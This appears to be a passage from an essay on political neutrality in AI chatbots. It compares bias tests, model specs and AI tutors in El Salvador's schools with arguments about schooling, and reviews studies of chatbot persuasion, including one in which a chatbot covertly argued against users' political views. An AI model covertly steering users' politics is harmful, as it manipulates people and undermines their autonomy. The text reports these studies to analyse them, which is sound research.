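Anthropic has assessed political bias in each of its models since February 2025. All six models in this comparison now have successors, so the comparison doesn't show which model is most even-handed at the end of 2026. However, Anthropic published the requests and grading instructions, so other researchers can repeat the test on newer models.

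### How much a good score proves

In the tests by Fisher and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic, one of the models being tested also graded the answers, and it may have favoured its own. Anthropic's results are some evidence against this, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated both Gemini and Grok slightly above itself. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the same answers, the two graders agreed about even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise.

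Anthropic correctly concludes that the models were more consistent than people, but graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. AI graders are trained on much the same text, so they could share a slant that comparing their grades wouldn't reveal. People may have disagreed more often because they have different ideas of fair treatment. If so, a test with AI graders loses the information in that disagreement.

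The graders also differed over what counts as helping. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that they disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user wanted. Suppose a model writes a speech for one party but answers the other party's request with a paragraph about the importance of debate. Whether that pair is even-handed depends on what we think the model should have done for the second user.

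An average can also hide a concentrated bias. Suppose a model treated both sides equally on 141 of the 150 topics and was completely one-sided on the other nine. It would score 94 percent, the same as a model whose lapses were spread randomly across topics. If the nine included abortion, guns and immigration, many voters would care mostly about those. Anthropic acknowledges that it counted every pair equally and that a better test might give more weight to the topics the public cares about.

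A model with a perfect score could still have serious faults. It could write equally persuasive essays for and against a false claim about election fraud. It could also write even-handed essays on request but raise its own political theories in a conversation about baseball. Critics complained to the US government about Grok's false and offensive claims, not about unequal help with essays, so their complaints are compatible with Grok 4's score of 96 percent.

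Anthropic's test also covers only single replies to short requests, mainly about American politics. A real user may talk to a model about vouchers every evening for a month. Small differences in emphasis could add up over that time, or the user could get bored and ignore them. We can't tell which from either company's test, because neither measures how the answers affect users' opinions.

Another approach is to let ordinary people judge the answers. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, who found that people overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Both Democrats and Republicans saw it, which makes the result harder to dismiss as partisan complaint than if only Republicans had, especially as Americans in Torres's survey were more forgiving of a teacher who shared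 their politics. When the researchers prompted the models to be more neutral, many produced answers that more users trusted.

People can perceive slant in an unbiased answer, since an accurate answer can happen to suit one party. Their ratings are better evidence of bias on questions of value, such as how to weigh equality against economic growth, because these have no correct answer.

The people who write a test decide what it covers. OpenAI took many of its topics from party platforms. This is a sensible way to find political disputes, but it will miss moral disputes that the parties ignore. Both parties might say nothing about whether it is wrong to eat meat or whether a wife should defer to her husband. A model could take the same side on these questions in every conversation and still get an excellent score for political neutrality.

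### Published rules for contested questions

OpenAI kept objectivity as a default when it reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT may take a side when a user requests it, but shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. A Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), adds that a guess about the user's preferences isn't enough reason to take a side. The new version also includes guidance on using past chats and memories. So if the mother has complained about public schools before, GPT may remember it, but it shouldn't quietly give her only the case for vouchers. OpenAI rejects reflective neutrality except for users who explicitly choose it.

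OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for this restraint. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", which it prefers not to do because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Like Ackerman's appeal to autonomy, this reason won't persuade anyone who thinks obedience matters more.

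Other parts of the Spec are openly non-neutral. The October 2025 version included red-line principles under which human safety and human rights are paramount, and Mowshowitz found these principles unchanged a year later. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its aims. This is understandable for a company but unrelated to fairness between viewpoints. A model could become more cautious about a topic because one side's supporters are more likely to sue.

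People seem to support OpenAI's principle of objectivity but disagree about particular answers on politics, where objectivity matters most. In research published in August 2025, OpenAI compared people's preferences among answers with rankings that a model produced by following the Spec. The two matched about 80 percent of the time, and agreement was high on objectivity. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

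Anthropic says its constitution describes its intentions for "Claude's values and behavior" and is the final authority on how it wants Claude to turn out, so it doesn't present Claude as free of values. One of the values it wants Claude to have is reticence about contested political questions, except where the evidence is clear.

In its 2025 report on political bias, Anthropic sets more detailed aims. Claude should be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise, and should prefer neutral words to politically loaded ones. It should also make the best case for "most viewpoints" on request, which means Anthropic has to decide which viewpoints to exclude.

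Anthropic also lists character traits on which it has trained models since early 2024, and some of them imply a view about how people should form their opinions. In one, written in the first person, Claude believes "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". Many adults would appreciate this because they want information, not a tutorial. Socrates would have disagreed, and Brighouse might too, because he wants schools to invite pupils to criticise the values they have learned. Leaving people's convictions alone is a defensible policy, but it suits some convictions better than others. Anthropic calls the method experimental and says it regularly revises the traits.

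According to Constantin, OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about its constitution. Anthropic argues that publishing the constitution still helps people tell which of Claude's behaviours the company intended and make informed choices. This is a real benefit and a partial form of system transparency, but readers still need test results to find out how the model actually behaves.

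Businesses that build their own products on Claude don't have to follow Anthropic's standards of even-handedness. They may configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. A Catholic publisher could offer a study assistant that presents the church's teaching on marriage as true, and a secular publisher could offer one that presents it as mistaken. Anthropic tested Claude with the instructions from its own app, so its figures of 94 and 95 percent don't describe either product.

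## Where the comparison between schools and AI holds and fails

People who argue from schools to AI may be comparing the model to a pupil, with its training as the curriculum, or to a teacher, with its users as the pupils. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because both involve passing on values. Gutmann's argument about forming a chooser has different consequences for each, because the model is the one being formed in the first and the users are in the second.

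### The model as a pupil

Gutmann argued that adults must encourage some of a child's desires before the child can choose rationally. Similarly, developers have to train a language model towards some kinds of answer before it is much use as an assistant, and this training will favour some views over others. A model that has only learned to predict text can continue a sermon as readily as an atheist's blog post. If asked whether eating meat is wrong, it may produce a yes, a no or a list of similar questions, depending on what sort of web page the question resembles.

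The moral part of the argument applies less well to AI. Gutmann and Ackerman were arguing about how to treat a child who will one day run her own life and vote. If a developer trains a model not to recommend political candidates, it is hard to say whose future has become less open. Even someone who thinks models have interests would need a separate argument that a model has a claim to choose among ways of life. Without that argument, the main reason to care about a model's values is how they affect the people who use it.

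Brighouse's worry that schools manufacture citizens' consent has a close parallel in AI. A company that trains a model on a set of rules and then asks it whether the rules are fair should be cautious about the answer.

Researchers can also isolate the effect of a curriculum more easily in models than in pupils. A school reform shows only the difference between two courses, but a developer can train two copies of a model on different texts and leave a third unchanged. Comparing each trained copy with the third shows the effect of each set of texts separately. The claim that every curriculum shapes its pupils is therefore testable for models, though the third copy has already learned from its original training text.

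### The model as a teacher

A forty-year-old woman who asks a chatbot about school vouchers already has a sense of who she is and what matters to her, so Gutmann's argument doesn't justify a developer in shaping her values. The argument applies in full to a six-year-old who talks to an AI tutor every day. The tutor will praise some answers and discourage others before the child can approve of the values behind its responses. Somebody must choose those values, but in Gutmann's view, having the right values doesn't give a developer authority over other people's children.

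Fisher and colleagues come close to drawing this comparison in their paper on political neutrality. They take their definitions from Rawls and the First Amendment, both of which concern the state, and argue that the same principles apply to private AI developers. They also count higher education, along with the media and government, among the fields where neutrality may serve the public. They cite the Kalven Committee, which in 1967 advised the University of Chicago to stay neutral on political questions.

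The committee's reasoning fits a chatbot less well than a university. The committee wanted the university to be silent so that individual professors and students would be free to argue. A chatbot has no professors or students who can take a position on vouchers if it declines to.

### What sets a chatbot apart from a school

Parents must send their children to school or arrange an alternative that the state accepts, but nobody has to use a chatbot. The Amish in *Yoder* objected partly to being forced, and an adult who dislikes a chatbot's politics can't make that complaint. An employee whose company has chosen one model for everybody comes closer to having that complaint. Most adults can also recognise that an answer is only one view, which Justice Alito doubted a five-year-old could do.

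Switching is easier too. A family may have to move house to change schools, while an adult can open a different chatbot in a minute. Switching takes longer if the old one has learned her habits, but she can ask it to summarize them for the new one. But she can only leave because of a slant if she notices it.

An AI company also lacks a school board's authority to spend taxes and enforce attendance. Ackerman and Rawls wanted neutrality mainly as a limit on power over people who disagree, and a company that offers a product to adults has less of that power. It is more like a newspaper publisher. Fisher and colleagues cite private companies' free speech rights as one reason neutrality may not always be desirable.

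All of this makes a slanted chatbot easier to defend than a slanted school, but the number of people it reaches makes it harder to defend. To take invented figures, suppose that 1,000 teachers each persuade three pupils to share their politics, and that half the teachers lean left and half lean right. The effects on the next election roughly cancel out. By contrast, a model with 100 million users that changes the mind of only one in a thousand, but always in the same direction, moves 100,000 people. How much this matters depends on whether chatbots actually change people's minds.

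### Whether chatbots change users' politics

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment on this by several of the neutrality paper's researchers. They gave each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without saying which. All three were versions of GPT-3.5, a now very old OpenAI model, with hidden instructions to create the bias.

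In one task, people discussed two obscure subjects with the chatbot. One was covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot moved towards the conservative position, and their odds of a more conservative change were about 2.7 times those of Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot moved towards the liberal position, and their odds of a more liberal change were about 2.2 times those of Republicans who used the neutral one.

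In the other task, people acted as a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percent of the budget and gave veterans 5.5 percent more. Republicans with the liberal chatbot took 6.6 percent away from public safety and added 5.0 percent to education.

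People who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as people who didn't. Those who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less, but the researchers couldn't assign knowledge at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference.

Like a school, a chatbot can be neutral in its aims and still lack neutrality of effect. The neutral chatbot had refused to take a side on 76 percent of the questions in a standard test of political views. Yet on subjects that liberals usually support, it moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further. About four in five people had opened the conversation by asking what the subject was, and they may have learned something that made the liberal position more attractive.

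The experiment measured opinions immediately after one conversation, mostly about matters on which people had no firm view. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, covering nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and choosing the right instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The models persuaded mainly by giving people a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

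These people had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, and Hackenburg and colleagues warned that it was unclear how often anybody would do so outside a survey. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) addressed that question. The researchers built a chatbot platform and had 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening.

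Eight weeks of this moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. That conversation moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, or to about the 64th percentile. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by an estimated 1 percentage point in the first group and 21 in the second, and the smaller shift could easily be zero.

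One reason for the gap is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But the effect was also small among people who did see the arguments, at an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing remark seems to persuade people much less than a sustained discussion does.

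This should reassure people who fear that a company could quietly swing an election through ordinary chats, although Velez and colleagues point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election. It is less reassuring about schools, because homework can require a pupil to discuss the economy with an AI tutor even if the subject would not otherwise have come up.

Velez and colleagues also paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, a task rather like homework. The chatbot gave some of them a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The first figure is within the range of most effects of China's new politics textbooks, which pupils studied for three years. The comparison is rough, since these participants were paid adults and the Chinese students answered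 their survey long after the lessons, but it suggests that setting the topic matters a great deal.

### El Salvador's AI tutors

Most of the differences that protect an adult user disappear when a government puts an AI tutor into public schools. The users are children who have to attend and can't switch to another tutor for the lesson, and the state backs the tutor.

El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Launches Sovereign AI Tutor Program to Revolutionize Public Education* (2025) reported in August 2025 that El Salvador planned to build its own AI tutor. The national AI agency would fit it to the country's "educational needs and values" and process all the data within the country. That December, President Nayib Bukele and xAI announced a partnership instead of this plan, or perhaps alongside it. Over two years, xAI would deploy Grok in more than 5,000 public schools as a "curriculum-aligned"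 tutor for over a million students, and would develop the system with the government (xAI, 2025). Bukele called the country "a testbed for innovation".

According to Dinero's *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo*, the partners also promised to create rules for governance, auditing and safety, and presented Grok as a system that prioritizes objectivity and truthfulness. They didn't announce who would decide how the tutor handles contested subjects.

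Control therefore seems to be divided. The government sets the national curriculum, which settles some questions in advance. xAI trains the model, which largely determines how the tutor responds when a pupil asks about something the curriculum leaves out. The partners have promised to develop the system together, but that doesn't settle who has final say over the tutor's standing instructions. This matters because a change like the unauthorised one made to Grok's instructions in May 2025 could reach every classroom on the same day, which no single teacher could do.

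The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025) reported that the government had banned inclusive language in state schools. In Spanish, this usually means gender-neutral forms such as *todes* in place of *todos*. A tutor takes a side in this dispute whether it follows the ban or uses such forms. A harder case would be a 15-year-old asking whether Bukele's popular war against gangs has gone too far, because the ministry works for Bukele and xAI is his partner. Gutmann's principle of nonrepression would require the tutor to help the pupil consider the criticisms as well as the achievements, whatever the government or a majority of voters wanted.

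By September 2026, the wider school reform had reached more than 1,000 schools, and Bukele wanted to extend it to all public schools within 18 months (Betty Carranza, *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*, 2026). He had publicised test results from a pilot in which 1,198 students at 171 schools did about as well in reading, mathematics and science as the average student in Germany or Sweden. After criticism, he explained that the results weren't national averages. The pilot schools had joined because they had suitable buildings, internet connections and willing communities, and he acknowledged a selection effect (Diario La Página, *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools*, 2026).

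Crediting the results to Grok would also be a mistake. Bukele said that AI tutors weren't solely responsible, since the schools had also received teacher training and other support. Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs also supply AI tools, according to El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026). Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) reports that the reform began with ten schools in 2024, before the xAI agreement. Elon Musk wrote in August 2026 that Grok was "providing schooling in El Salvador", but that doesn't establish how many pupils use it or for which subjects. A test of reading, mathematics and science also can't show whether a tutor has changed pupils' political or religious beliefs.

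Other institutions have some influence through funding. In March 2026, the World Bank approved a $501 million loan for the reform, with payments that depend partly on progress in learning and effective use of technology (World Bank, 2026). The classroom part focuses on reading and mathematics, so the education ministry has a reason to care about pupils' progress in those subjects but no particular reason to care whether the tutor is fair to the opposition. *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* quotes Jen Kha of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who said the schools got Grok free (Martínez, 2026). If the ministry isn't paying for Grok, it may find it harder to insist on changes.

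Governments can avoid many of these problems by limiting what a tutor does. In Peru, about 4,500 students in their last year at 85 public secondary schools in Lima have used an AI mathematics tutor and career coach since March 2026, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026). The partners include Anthropic and Microsoft. A mathematics tutor will seldom have to discuss the president, but as Ebels-Duggan's example of the army showed, a career coach's list of suitable jobs contains judgments about which lives are worth considering.

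### Whether competition could replace neutrality

A defender of opinionated models could argue that individual models don't need to be neutral if the market offers enough different slants. We don't expect every newspaper to be impartial, and many readers prefer one that isn't. Competition would also prevent one company from deciding for everyone what counts as balance and which questions are contested.

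The worst offenders may also lose customers. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose chatbot argued with them rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. Each effect was small, a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. People didn't clearly send fewer messages, but the researchers were paying them to keep chatting, so this doesn't show whether ordinary customers would leave.

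Even when the slants of different AI models balance out across the market, each user can still be swayed by the model they use. Suppose two groups of 500 undecided voters would each split evenly on a proposal. The first group uses a model that leads 60 percent of its users to vote yes, and the second uses one that leads 60 percent to vote no. The proposal still gets 500 votes, 300 from the first group and 200 from the second. But the first group casts 50 more yes votes than it would have, and the second casts 50 more no votes, so at least 100 people voted differently because of the model they happened to use. Opposing slants work better in a courtroom, where the same jurors hear both lawyers.

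Few people are likely to consult two chatbots about every question. If users also tend to prefer models that agree with them, as Fisher and colleagues report, companies will have a reason to build models that agree instead of presenting opposing arguments. People would then have a choice of chatbots but see little competition between ideas.

Choosing a model by its politics is also difficult. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a model's average leaning from its leaning on a particular topic, and the two can differ. On gun control, the paper classed Grok 4.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet as conservative-leaning and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as liberal-leaning. A customer who picked a model for its general reputation could easily get the opposite of what she wanted on the issue she cared about most. Labels for each topic would help, but someone would have to update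 them as companies replaced their models.

Outside auditors can make competition work better. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion must appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can ask the same questions every month and look for changes. This is an advantage over schools, where nobody can repeat Ms. Wishner's remark about President Obama to a thousand identical classes. For adults who can compare models and read the results of such tests, a varied market is a reasonable substitute for strict neutrality in each model, as long as the models answer factual questions accurately.

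A pupil in a public school can't choose among competing AI tutors if the ministry has chosen hers. The ministry could approve several tutors and let families pick, much as Ebels-Duggan would let them pick schools. But it would still have to decide which tutors were acceptable, and a girl whose parents chose one that never mentioned other ways of life would not benefit from the variety available to her classmates. She would be better served by a tutor that was even-handed on contested questions, with published instructions and answers that people independent of the government and the supplier could test.
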